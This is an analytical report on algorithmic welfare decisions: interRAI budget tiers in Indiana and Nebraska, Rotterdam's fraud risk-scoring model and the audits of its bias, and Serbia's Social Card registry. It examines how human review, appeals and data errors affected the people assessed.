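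FSSA says that trained people make the final decisions and that every potential denial gets a second review. Reviewing only the potential denials is sensible, because a wrongful denial can leave a disabled person without home care. But the reported figures don't show how many of the 1,721 people the reviewers cleared, or how often a reviewer reversed a denial indicated by the assessment. It is also unclear whether reviewers gather new evidence or just check that the first assessor followed the instructions. Without that information, we can't tell whether the second review does much to prevent wrongful denials.

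The agency's best argument is that the old assessment approved too many cases. Mitch Roob said a tool that approved more than 99 percent of cases deserved questioning, and his spokesman said internal estimates put the correct approval rate at about 90 percent. Roob has a point, because a check that approves nearly everyone can be as much a formality as one that refuses nearly everyone. FSSA also considered the old tool poorly standardised and unsuitable for children.

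Still, many of the people assessed had qualified before, and developmental disabilities seldom go away, so one would expect a very high approval rate at renewal. The 90 percent estimate would be more convincing if FSSA explained how it reached that figure. The estimate could also do harm if assessors or reviewers treat it as a target. At that rate the state would have denied about 1,550 people in six months, twice as many as it did.

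Shackleford's objections include a "three-day lookback window", yes-or-no questions and the difficulty families have in getting their own records. A person with epilepsy could have three good days before an assessment and a terrible week after it. Nebraska uses the same interRAI questionnaires for adults and school-age children, but officials there describe windows of three, seven and 30 days for different questions, with longer ones for some serious risks. If Indiana follows the same instructions, the objection to the three-day window applies to only part of the assessment.

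People have 33 days to appeal, and FSSA says they keep their services meanwhile. Sandweiss reported that FSSA paused denials in September, saying it needed time to look for trends and train case workers on the new tools. By October it was reviewing assessments (Klemann 2026, *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool*). If case workers still needed training nine months after the launch, some of their earlier answers were probably unreliable, and a second reviewer who relied on those answers would have repeated the mistakes.

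### Nebraska's budget tiers

Nebraska's system is closer to the one Arkansas used in 2016. Since July 2025, an interRAI assessment of each person with a developmental disability has produced a case-mix index, which compares the cost of supporting that person with the average. An index of 1.0 is average. The state uses the index to put the person in a budget tier. The "intermediate" tier, for example, runs from 0.76 to 1.23.

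Nicholas Bessey's yearly budget fell by 35 percent, from about $194,000 to $126,000, when the state placed him in that tier. In the notice to his guardian, the state wrote that his level "has not changed". At a hearing in January 2026, she pointed out errors in his assessment, including answers about his health conditions, medication and need for help with meals. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) quotes the resulting order, which accepted that she had pointed out incorrectly scored answers but upheld the cut because she had not shown that correcting any of them would change his funding.

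That is very hard to show. The petition alleges that no regulation or public manual explains how answers become a tier. A family can therefore prove that an answer is wrong without being able to prove that it affected the tier.

Other families had similar experiences. Curt Safranek listed 49 problems with his son's assessment, and officials corrected several answers, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. The index stayed at 1.23, just 0.01 short of the next tier. The corrected answers may not have affected the index, since most of the questions in Arkansas had no effect on hours either, but Safranek had no way to check.

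Doug Straub, who cannot speak or walk, got the worst possible scores for daily activities and understanding, but his index was only 1.06. His assessor had marked wandering and verbal abuse as "not present". Both answers were literally true, like the Arkansas assessor's answer that an amputee had no foot problems.

By the end of January 2026 the state had closed 107 appeals and reversed none of its decisions. It upheld 61 decisions, and the other 46 appeals were withdrawn or dismissed. Some of those 46 families had obtained changes before a hearing, so officials made corrections more often than the lack of reversals suggests. The department says its appeals office is independent of the disability division, but Tony Green, who directs that division, signed the order in Bessey's case.

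The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services makes the state's case for the new system in its *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). Previously, the state reassessed someone only if the team planning that person's care asked for it. Families and providers had reason to ask only when needs grew, so discretion over when to reassess tended to push budgets up, and some people went years without a new assessment. The state now reassesses everyone annually.

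| Result of reassessment | Old system, 2018–2024 | interRAI, July 2025–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People reassessed | 17,741 | 4,570 |
| Same tier | 77.3% | 53.2% |
| Higher tier | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| Lower tier | 10.2% | 17.2% |

The remaining people under interRAI moved between waivers or had no earlier tier to compare.

About 785 people dropped a tier or more in eleven months, compared with an average of about 258 a year under the old system. That is hard to reconcile with the department's conclusion that outcomes are not "materially different" from before. Many more people gained, however, which is evidence against the theory that Nebraska designed the system only to save money. The figures don't distinguish people whose needs had changed from people whom the new questionnaire measures differently. Straub's father says his son's abilities haven't changed for decades.

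In April 2026 legislators required a supervisor to review any assessment that reduces a person's services. Supervisors check that documents support the answers and that the assessor followed procedure. This review could catch a false statement that someone eats without help, but supervisors do not assess whether the resulting budget is enough to keep the person safe. The department's August report does not include the number of assessments that supervisors changed.

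Bessey's lawyers announced the lawsuit in May, in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026), two months after filing the amended petition. They argue that the notice was inadequate and that the state had to publish its criteria and hold a public hearing before using them. They want the court to order the state to stop using interRAI to set budgets until it adopts lawful rules, and to restore services it has cut. People whose budgets rose would keep the extra money, so the state would pay for the new system's increases without its savings.

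The arguments closely follow those in Arkansas, so a victory might have the same limits. Nebraska could publish the criteria, hold the hearing and go on using the same tiers, though families could then work out which answers matter. The Eighth Circuit, which decided *Elder*, also covers Nebraska, but Bessey's case is in a state court, which does not have to follow it. No ruling has been reported. According to the petition, state law suspends the cut to Bessey's budget while the court considers the case.

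Other families have asked for a general pause, and four state lawmakers joined them in August (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). The department had planned a four-month evaluation by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, but on 31 August it announced that it would choose an evaluator by competitive bidding instead (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, 2026, *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation*). The evaluator is meant to test whether the assessments and the budget tiers are reliable, more than a year after the state began using them to set people's budgets.

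## Rotterdam: a model chose whom to investigate and officials investigated them

The formulas in Arkansas and Nebraska set how much care or money people received. Rotterdam's model had a smaller formal role. It picked which welfare recipients to re-examine, and an official then decided whether the city was paying them correctly.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare each year. Dutch law requires them to report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city investigates up to 6,000 recipients a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), from a joint investigation by WIRED and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. The city chose some of these people at random, some because of anonymous tips and some by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood. Between 2017 and 2021, the model chose up to a third of those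 investigated.

### From old investigations to a letter

The city began developing the model in August 2016 with the consultancy Accenture and a local university of applied sciences. The project team's own account, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), makes the work sound rather improvised. The first laptop was too slow, and the databases, which held records on about 80,000 people, came without a good description of their contents. Much of the first data showed people as they were after an investigation. A model trained on it would have been predicting results that the data already contained, so the team had to ask for more data.

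The version of the model that journalists later obtained used data on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. A label on each record showed whether investigators had found an unlawful payment, which could result from an honest mistake or deliberate fraud. The model had 315 inputs. Among these, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) mentions the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

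The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is a woman or has children. Each answer determines the next question, and after at most nine questions the person ends up with a number. One tree predicts badly, so the training software builds a second tree to correct some of its mistakes, a third to correct some of those that remain, and so on. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. It combined a person's 500 numbers and rescaled the result to a risk score between 0 (probably lawful) and 1 (probably unlawful):

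risk score = rescaled(tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree 500)

Because the questions depend on earlier answers, the same characteristic can count differently for different people. Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the city had investigated twice, entered her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the model. The reconstruction started with an imaginary average person, who scored 0.35. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.42, and 20 years at the same address lowered it to 0.39. When she changed the gender from male to female, the score rose by about 0.1, to 0.51, but across all the records, changing only the gender moved the average score by less than 0.02. Her final score was 0.643, a high risk.

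The city then ranked everyone by score. It invited the people at the top for an interview, with exceptions such as people it had examined recently, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. Each year, the city set the number of invitations, usually between 1,000 and 1,500, and built a new model using the results of the latest re-examinations.

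### How a comment became a 1

Caseworkers had contributed to the process long before the letter arrived, because some of the model's inputs were impressions of clients that they had recorded in a database about the city's efforts to help people find jobs. By the journalists' count, 54 of the 315 inputs, or 17 percent, were subjective assessments of things such as a person's appearance, assertiveness and ability to deal with setbacks.

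Such notes can be useful for their original purpose. A caseworker who writes that someone's clothes are unsuitable for a job application may want to help them find better ones. The clothes are much less obviously relevant to whether the city is paying the right amount of welfare.

Some of the notes also reached the model without their content, because the software converted any text in a comment field to 1 and an empty field to 0.

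| What the caseworker wrote | What the model received |
|---|---|
| "Shows no desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| "Shows desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Suppose that one of the 500 trees tested whether the field contained a comment, and assigned −0.02 if it did and +0.03 if it didn't (these values are invented). The person the caseworker praised and the one they criticised would both get −0.02. Someone the caseworker had written nothing about would get a higher score, +0.03.

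Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the empty fields slightly raised the score of a hypothetical migrant worker. The model received a 0 for an empty field, whether the caseworker had little to say about the person or the two could hardly talk to each other.

The caseworkers' manual for assessing people did not mention that their notes would go into a risk score. Caseworkers could not have known that a kind remark would count the same as a harsh one, so they had no reason to word their notes differently or to object.

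A committee convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, later reviewed the inputs. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) advised cities not to use open text fields or traits such as assertiveness and professional appearance. They also said that a single clash with an official should not affect someone's risk score permanently.

Other judgements by caseworkers kept their meaning and could change a person's ranking substantially. The journalists showed this with an invented man called Yusef. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, with higher numbers meaning a higher risk. Making him a migrant who spoke Arabic and not Dutch moved him up 3,396 places. Giving him roommates and a home in a mostly migrant neighbourhood added another 5,245, which put him at 25,456, still below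 the riskiest tenth, which began at 27,000. His caseworker's doubt that he would find a job added 3,290 places and moved him into that tenth.

These ranks are estimates because the journalists had to simulate the other 30,000 scores, and each step might be larger or smaller in a different order. But the example shows that a caseworker's opinion about one matter could help trigger an investigation into another. Poor Dutch could also count twice, because caseworkers often expected people who had not passed the language requirement to take longer to find work.

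### How well the model worked

The city tested an early version in 2017 by examining 151 people with high scores and comparing them with a random control group. About 40 percent of the high scorers lost their benefits or had to pay money back, as did 30 percent of the control group. The table's middle row is each total minus the share whose benefits ended.

| Result of re-examination | High scorers | Control group |
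|---|---|---|
| Benefits ended | 22% | 9% |
| Money reclaimed, benefits continued | About 18% | About 21% |
| Neither | About 60% | About 70% |

The model's whole advantage came from cases in which the city ended the benefits. The project team calculated that this difference was statistically significant, so it was probably not due to luck. The team also thought the model did better than older methods, such as profiles based on living arrangements, but had too few cases to be sure.

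Lighthouse Reports found that, according to later internal documents, the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. The city had found unlawful payments to about 21 percent of people in a random sample. If "more accurate" means that a larger share of investigations found something, the model would have raised that share to about 31 or 32 percent. The pilot's control group had a higher rate than the random sample, perhaps because the city counted cases differently. On either set of figures, most of the people the model picked had no payments that needed to be stopped or repaid.

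Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's ROC curve and called the model "essentially random guessing". An ROC curve plots the share of unlawful cases a model catches against the share of lawful cases it wrongly flags. Rotterdam's curve was only slightly better than the diagonal line that random selection would produce. The project team, however, had claimed in the heading of its section on the pilot's hit rates that the model works.

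Mitchell's phrase seems too harsh for a model that more than doubled the rate at which benefits were ended in the pilot. But the city's claim isn't very reassuring either, because a small improvement can be useful to an office that must choose thousands of people to check and still be a poor reason to suspect any one of them.

One serious problem with the model's training data was that the city had chosen many of the people to investigate on the basis of tips or themes. As a result, investigators had found something unlawful in about half of those 12,707 cases, far more than the 21 percent in the random sample. The model therefore reflected the city's earlier suspicions as well as people's behaviour. For example, if neighbours' tips were more reliable than other methods and more often concerned women, the model would have associated being a woman with unlawful payments even if women and men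 broke the rules equally often.

The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size as the data would have included about 880. Age was still the most influential input by far, and being young raised a person's score.

### The interview

A re-examination could be a check of documents such as bank statements and proof of address, or it could be much more intrusive. In one case, investigators went through a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

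Imane, a mother of three whom the model had ranked as high risk, went to her interview in October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery. She brought her rental contract, copies of her passports and months of bank statements she had printed at the library. The investigators told her she had brought the wrong statements and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. She refused, and they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later.

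Ceelie had to explain why her brother had given her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close her case and found no wrongdoing, just as it had found none in 2015.

A municipal official called an income consultant carried out the re-examination and decided whether the payments had been lawful. Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, said that consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and had the final say on removing benefits. The evidence supports her. Consultants could ask for documents the model had never used. In the pilot, most high scorers neither lost their benefits nor had to return money, so consultants evidently did not treat a high score as proof.

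But Jacqueline Nieuwstraten, a lawyer who has handled dozens of appeals against the city's penalties, says that investigators did not properly consider people's circumstances and that the system was quick to punish.

According to the Algorithm Register, consultants carried out the re-examination in the same way however the city had selected the person, but the entry does not specify whether they saw the score or knew that the model had picked someone. A consultant who knew that a person ranked among the riskiest in the city might search longer through the bank statements, a form of automation bias. If the consultants in the pilot knew who the high scorers were, the model could also have looked more accurate than it was.

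The 2017 pilot remains the best guide to how these investigations ended. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier report with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, found that the city had investigated thousands of high scorers since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds. It did not give the number who had to repay money or the number the city cleared. The city's penalty figures, such as the 2,400 for 2019, also include people whom the model did not select.

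The pilot also had no category for people who were receiving too little. The city counted an investigation as a "hit" only if it ended benefits or recovered money, although the city told the journalists that it wanted to spot changes quickly so that residents would receive neither too much nor too little.

### Who checked the selection

So a human decided whether someone's benefits stopped, but that doesn't mean a human also checked that the model had picked the right people to investigate.

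Officials had some influence over the list, because they set the number of invitations and skipped people they had recently examined. In the pilot, many of those selected dropped out before an examination. Gemeente Rotterdam summarised the reasons as timeliness and "positive outflow", meaning that people left welfare for a good reason such as a job. These filters are sensible, but they don't require anyone to check whether a person's score made sense.

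The journalists' accounts of this step differ. WIRED reported that officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate, which leaves room for some judgement. The earlier report with VPRO said the city put high scorers under investigation "automatically". The register describes no stage at which an official could read a high scorer's file and decide not to investigate. It mentions a "human test" for high-risk algorithms, but in this case that test was the re-examination itself.

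Rotterdam doesn't seem to have had even a nominal review of who was selected for investigation. A score and a few practical filters were apparently enough to start one. In Indiana, by contrast, a state employee had to approve a contractor's recommendation to refuse benefits, however little time there was to check it.

An official who did want to check a selection would have had little information to help them. El Aazani and colleagues point out that the city could explain a choice only by saying how many of the model's decision trees had selected the person because of their age, how many because of their living arrangements, and so on. With a simple profile, they write, the city could tell someone that it had selected them because of their age group and type of household. An official can judge whether that is a good reason, and the person can dispute it. The committee concluded that cities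 should not use models as complex as Rotterdam's for this purpose.

People under investigation usually did not know whether the model had picked them. Oran, a 35-year-old whom the city accused of fraud over a loan from a relative, asked for his scores and waited five months to get them. He learned that his score was in the highest 15 percent, but that the city had selected him as part of a check on single men.

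Being cleared did not protect people from another selection either. Ceelie's 2015 investigation found nothing wrong, and the model picked her in 2021.

### Testing the model from the inside

Journalists usually have to study a government algorithm through its results, but in this case they got the model itself. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), they had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It later handed over the model too, when faced with possible court action.

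The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent graphs instead, but their code contained the individual records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data, but they decided to use it for their analysis first.

They ran two kinds of test, counting anyone in the riskiest tenth of the records as flagged. They began by scoring people as they were and comparing groups. If the model flagged women and men at the same rate, then:

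P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both, so any difference between the copies had to come from gender. Comparing the men's and women's original scores would not have shown that gender itself was the reason for a difference, because the women might, for example, have been younger.

| Comparison | People as they were | Only this characteristic changed |
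|---|---|---|
| Had not passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with people who had | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents, compared with people without children | Slightly more than twice as likely | Parents of one child 9% above an even share |
| Women, compared with men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Language had the clearest effect of the three. About 20 inputs related to it. When the journalists changed all the inputs about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The model had no input for ethnicity, but language is a fairly good stand-in for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination.

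Most of the difference shown for parents in the table's middle column came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, rather than from parenthood itself.

The finding about women is the weakest. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged in the training data, but when the journalists repeated the test on artificial records made to resemble the real ones, the model flagged men slightly more often. Changing only the gender still gave women higher scores.

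Small differences could add up. The journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a struggling migrant mother, and then those of a single Dutch man. The model flagged people more than five times as often with the mother's characteristics as with the man's. The journalists chose characteristics they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the test shows how far scores could diverge but does not measure a typical gap.

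These tests could not establish whether the model was more often wrong about some groups than others, because the city would not tell the journalists what investigators had found in each case. A model meant to detect unlawful payments should flag a group more often if such payments are more common in it, and people with poor Dutch may well make more mistakes on complicated Dutch forms. But the city's records could not show whether unlawful payments were more common in some groups, because the records also reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate.

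The city acknowledged the bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but according to de Rotte, the city never ran it and used similar tests instead.

### The Court of Audit's report

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), an independent body that examines the city's policies, criticised the model in a report released in April 2021, two years before the journalists published their results. In the report's summary, *gekleurde technologie*, the court found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city had no complete list of them. Developers and users did not coordinate enough, so ethical questions could easily go unaddressed.

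The auditors, who used the welfare model as an example, could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices about it. They found that recipients could not see what part the model had played in their invitation. They also warned that an input for low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this.

The report also criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The 2017 pilot had included a control group, but it mainly compared the model with random selection, and the city had other ways of choosing people. The pilot also tested one early version, and the city built a new model every year.

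The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but also defended itself, arguing that it had chosen not to base decisions directly on an algorithm's conclusions. In a letter to the city council, the trade union FNV and the privacy group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) replied that the city was presenting a legal duty as its own policy, because European privacy law already restricts such decisions. The executive also argued that risk scores spared other residents from unnecessary checks. The two organisations answered that treating one group with prejudice does not become acceptable because everyone else has less trouble.

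They asked the council to stop the profiling immediately, but the city first tried to improve it. Its July plan provided for an algorithm expert and an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). According to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the city also told the national government that it checked whether inputs were useful and non-discriminatory and was improving its records of those checks.

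In August, Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, sent the council a list of the model's inputs and the changes the city had made. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the list. The importance figures show how much the model relied on each input, on a scale where the highest is 100.

| Input | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
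|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

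Removing the input for being a woman cannot have helped much on its own while the model still had an input for a mother's age at first birth, which indicates a person's sex almost as well.

The list also contradicts the city's entry in the register. According to the English translation of the entry, the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". But age was the most important input, and the city removed the inputs about health only in 2021. The entry might be accurate about nationality.

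### When the model stopped

According to the register, the model was in use from January 2017 to February 2022. Press accounts give earlier end dates. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the city decided in mid-2021 to put the model on hold, while the Pulitzer Center article dates the suspension to late 2021.

The January 2017 start date refers to the pilot. Regular use began later, and van Schie and colleagues date the system from 2018.

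The end dates are harder to reconcile, but they probably refer to different steps. The city chose people in yearly batches, so it could have decided in mid-2021 to stop using the model, finished the re-examinations it had already planned and formally closed the system in early 2022. Imane's interview in October 2021 would fit this. However, according to an older part of the register entry, an outside committee was to start supervising the model at the beginning of 2022, so the city may have expected for some time to switch it back on.

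The model had already been out of use for more than a year by the time of the journalists' 2023 investigation. Van Schie and colleagues give the impression that the investigation ended its use when they write that the city discontinued it in 2023. The city was working on a replacement, and de Rotte promised to announce details before the summer, but the city later gave up on that too. By July 2024, according to the register, the city could not rule out a link between the inputs and people's origin, and could not at that time develop an algorithm that fitted its policy.

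The Court of Audit has since looked at the city's algorithms again, at the council's request. Its second report was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

### The burden of being checked

The city's best argument for the model is that the city had to investigate somebody. An undetected overpayment adds to a resident's debt, and the city pointed out that the outcome gets worse for the resident the longer this goes on. A better method of selection also means fewer pointless investigations. To find 300 unlawful payments, the city would have to examine about 1,430 people at random selection's 21 percent success rate, but only about 950 if the model raised that rate by half, which would spare nearly 500 people an interview like Imane's.

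According to the pilot's estimate, the city could also save about €2 million a year if it used the model for 3,000 re-examinations. In practice it used the model for at most half that many, so the savings were presumably smaller.

But the model spread the remaining investigations unevenly. Young people, parents and people with poor Dutch were more likely to be called in, and could be called in again a few years later for much the same reasons. De Rotte said in 2023 that the city had switched to random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being investigated. This suggests that the city had come to accept some extra investigations in order to treat people equally.

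The model was not responsible for everything that went wrong in these investigations. Officials chose Oran using a theme they had thought up themselves, and he had a worse time than most of the people the model selected. The city deducted €6,000 from his benefits and refunded it only after two court appeals had cleared his name. He says he thought about suicide a lot during the investigation. Changes to the rules may have helped more people than ending the use of the model did. The city relaxed its limits on money from friends and family and let adults share a home without losing benefits. The number of penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021, when the model was still in use for at least part of the year.

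The committee that Algorithm Audit convened did not reject risk scores altogether. El Aazani and colleagues note that a re-examination is not formally a fraud investigation, a separate procedure that requires specific evidence. But a letter from the city can easily feel like an accusation. They argue that the information a city may use to select people should depend on what it does with them afterwards. For example, they would not let a city use low literacy to choose people for a strict check, because it is closely linked to origin. But if the city were offering help with the paperwork, low literacy could identify the people most likely to need it.

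## Serbia: a registry whose data social workers felt unable to contradict

In Rotterdam, an official who examined a welfare recipient could ask for documents that the model did not use. Social workers in Serbia also had to establish the facts of each case, but from March 2022 a central database supplied most of them. Many social workers acted as if they could not question that data.

Most of the documented cases concern financial social assistance, a monthly payment for very poor households. Amnesty International lists several conditions for receiving it. In October 2023 a person's monthly income had to be below 11,445 dinars (€97), which was less than the absolute poverty line of 12,500. A household could have no more than one room per person in its home and own at most half a hectare of land. Its movable property, including cars, could be worth no more than six times the basic payment,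 or 68,670 dinars (about €580), which is less than most working cars are worth.

### From a state record to a red notification

The Social Card registry holds about 135 pieces of data on each applicant or recipient, from the interior ministry, the tax administration, the pension fund, the employment service and the land survey office. It also covers relatives and others whose property might affect the claim, and the law allows data on a former unmarried partner. In *A System Adverse to the Poor*, a report on 2024 by the A 11 Initiative, Trifković, Marinković and colleagues write that some of the data have no bearing on eligibility, such as the place where someone registered their marriage. A 11 is a Serbian rights group that gives welfare recipients free legal help and campaigns to abolish the registry.

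The software updates and checks these data once or twice a month. It sends notifications to the local Centre for Social Work, which handles the case. Red marks the most urgent cases, yellow the less urgent ones, and green those that are not urgent. A red notification can also mean that someone may qualify for an additional benefit.

Article 17 of the Social Card Law requires each notification to instruct the social worker either to check the data against official records and public documents or to open proceedings because new facts may affect someone's rights. For a scrapped car, this check can be circular, because the notification comes from the interior ministry's vehicle records, which are also the official records the social worker would consult.

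The World Bank helped Serbia design the registry and draft the law, and funded the registry through an €82.6 million loan for wider public-sector reform. Adopting the law was a condition of the loan. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Bank describes such registries as a "tool for inclusion". The Bank expected Serbia's registry to help the government extend assistance to more people in a crisis. Amnesty asked the Bank five times how it had dealt with the risks to recipients, and had received no answer by the time it published its findings.

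### Mirjana's funeral donation

Mirjana, whose name Amnesty International changed, lived in social housing in Belgrade. In February 2023 her daughter died unexpectedly, and she could not afford the funeral. A local human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars (about €170) into her bank account to help.

Her case file contains a tax form that accompanied the payment, which is presumably how a gift got into the tax records that the registry uses for income data. Trifković and colleagues seem to describe the same case, and write that the gift appeared in those records as income from occasional or temporary work. The registry flagged the money, and the centre told Mirjana that she no longer qualified.

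Her tax record contained another mistake. A company whose development project had displaced her and her neighbours was paying for their new housing. The money went straight to the firm that managed the building, but the transfers named the residents as beneficiaries, so they looked like her income. These payments may have mattered more than the donation. For a new application, a centre considers the previous three months. If her centre did the same, the donation would have counted as 6,667 dinars a month, probably too little on its own to disqualify her.

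Mirjana appealed with free legal aid. She succeeded only on the second attempt, in November 2023, and had no financial support from the state in the meantime.

The Ministry of Labour, which runs the registry, disputed most of this account. It told Amnesty that Mirjana had lost her assistance because of "a social worker error" and insisted that the data could not have been wrong. Amnesty had seen her complete file and stood by its version. Even if the ministry is right, its answer is not very reassuring. The social worker should have asked what the money was for, but a tax record that describes a payment as earnings gives little reason to ask, and Mirjana could explain the payment only if somebody spoke to her before deciding.

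### False records and accurate ones

The registry's data led people to lose assistance in several ways, and correcting the data would have helped in only some of them. The first, third and fifth cases below come from Amnesty, and the second and fourth come from Trifković and colleagues.

| What the registry showed | What had happened | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mirjana's income | A donor had helped to pay for a funeral | Asking what the payment was for |
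| Three cars belonging to Petar's wife | The family had scrapped two of them | Accepting evidence from outside the registry |
| Jelena's earnings of 150,000 dinars | She had earned 6,000 | Comparing two government records |
| A family's earnings from seasonal work | The family had earned the money, but by law it did not count | Applying the law on seasonal work |
| Earnings of Edna's husband from scrap | He had earned about 45,000 dinars over several months | Overlooking irregular earnings, as before |

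Jelena, a single mother, gave her centre an official statement from the register of social insurance, which records earnings. It showed that she had worked for four days. The registry, also a state record, disagreed with the statement, and the centre relied on the registry to end her assistance. Staff told her they couldn't do anything because "it's the computer that says it".

Petar's case is unusually clear because the centre put its reasoning in writing. His wife cannot walk, and in May 2024 the family lost its assistance because the registry listed three cars in her name. The registration of two of them had expired in 2011 and 2013. In its decision, the centre recorded Petar's statement that those two had gone to a junkyard, but relied on the registry anyway. It valued the three cars at nearly a million dinars, including more than 600,000 for the two that no longer existed.

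Correcting the record might not have been enough, because the remaining car would still have been worth several times the limit of roughly 69,000 dinars. Petar's wife was transported in it, and Trifković and colleagues complain that the centre never considered whether the family needed it. Someone would have had to judge that need even if the register had been correct.

Some entries were implausible. A man identified as D. B. lost his assistance in November 2023 because the registry showed that he had earned 61,240 dinars from waste paper and cardboard in a single month. To earn that much at the prices of the time, he would have had to collect 21.4 tonnes, or 713 kilograms a day. He said he had never made more than 2,000 dinars a month. The entry may have an innocent explanation, because collectors without identity papers sometimes sell their material together under one person's identity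 card, and the tax record then shows the whole payment as that person's income. In that case, the record would be accurate about the sale but would greatly overstate the household's income.

In Kraljevo, a city in central Serbia, the entries were often right. More than a hundred families in one informal Roma settlement lost assistance in the first months because the registry had detected earnings from scrap, glass and plastic. Serbia's income rules date from 2011, but social workers had not previously counted such small, irregular sums. Their leniency had made a very harsh rule bearable, since many of these families sold scrap because the payment did not cover their food, though one could defend the change as equal treatment because a family's assistance should not depend on how lenient its social worker is.

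The registry also detected rises in income better than falls. Once someone loses assistance, the system stops processing their data and keeps them in a "passive state" for ten years. If their income falls again the next month, nobody gets a notification and they have to reapply. The ministry argues that monitoring people who no longer receive benefits would breach data protection law. That is a fair point, but it does not explain what happened to Katarina, a recipient in Kraljevo. Her centre based her payment from November 2022 to July 2023 on her household's November earnings alone, although its income from scrap varied widely from month to month.

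### Why social workers gave way

The law makes the registry the authoritative source for a social worker's decision. If a recipient says that an entry is wrong, the ministry says the recipient must get it corrected in the database it came from. When Bogdan, a father of four, asked about a bank account he said he did not have, the centre could not tell him which bank it was with and said he had to find the proof himself. Another recipient, Ratka, had to travel to the offices that held the records.

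This rule makes some sense, because a social worker should not be able to edit the tax records. But the centre could itself have asked the tax office, which would have been easier for an official than for a recipient who had just lost his income.

Social workers also had little time, because notifications come with internal deadlines. Trifković and colleagues report that centres often ended assistance without hearing from the recipient first. Some social workers postponed action by adding a written note, but they could then have to deal with the same notification again.

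Staff shortages made home visits harder. Serbia's centres lost 18.2 percent of their permanent employees between 2013 and 2022. At the end of 2022 they had 1,671 permanent professional staff for at least 700,000 users of all their services, or about 420 users each. Between 2020 and 2022, an average of eight centres had no social worker. One social worker told Amnesty International about a person who lost eligibility for living alone in a three-room house. Two of the rooms had no roof, which no database would have shown. She thought a social worker had to visit the home to check the registry's data, but an understaffed centre can't visit everyone.

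Social workers also told Amnesty that overriding a notification was not technically possible. The evidence suggests they meant only that they could not change the data, which is true by design, rather than that the software would reject a decision that contradicted the data. Dinko's family of nine had lost its assistance because of two cars his father had sold for scrap. The centre restored the payments after Dinko brought documents from the municipality and the police. A social worker could therefore reach a different result, at least with enough official documents, and could also postpone a decision by writing a note.

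Other social workers said they feared sanctions if they used their discretion to override a notification. The ministry could now see everything the centres did in the system, and staff in one centre described feeling watched and micromanaged. Amnesty does not report that the ministry had punished anyone for an override, but the possibility of sanctions could still deter staff. Mirjana's case is unlikely to have reassured them, because the ministry blamed the social worker for a decision that followed the registry.

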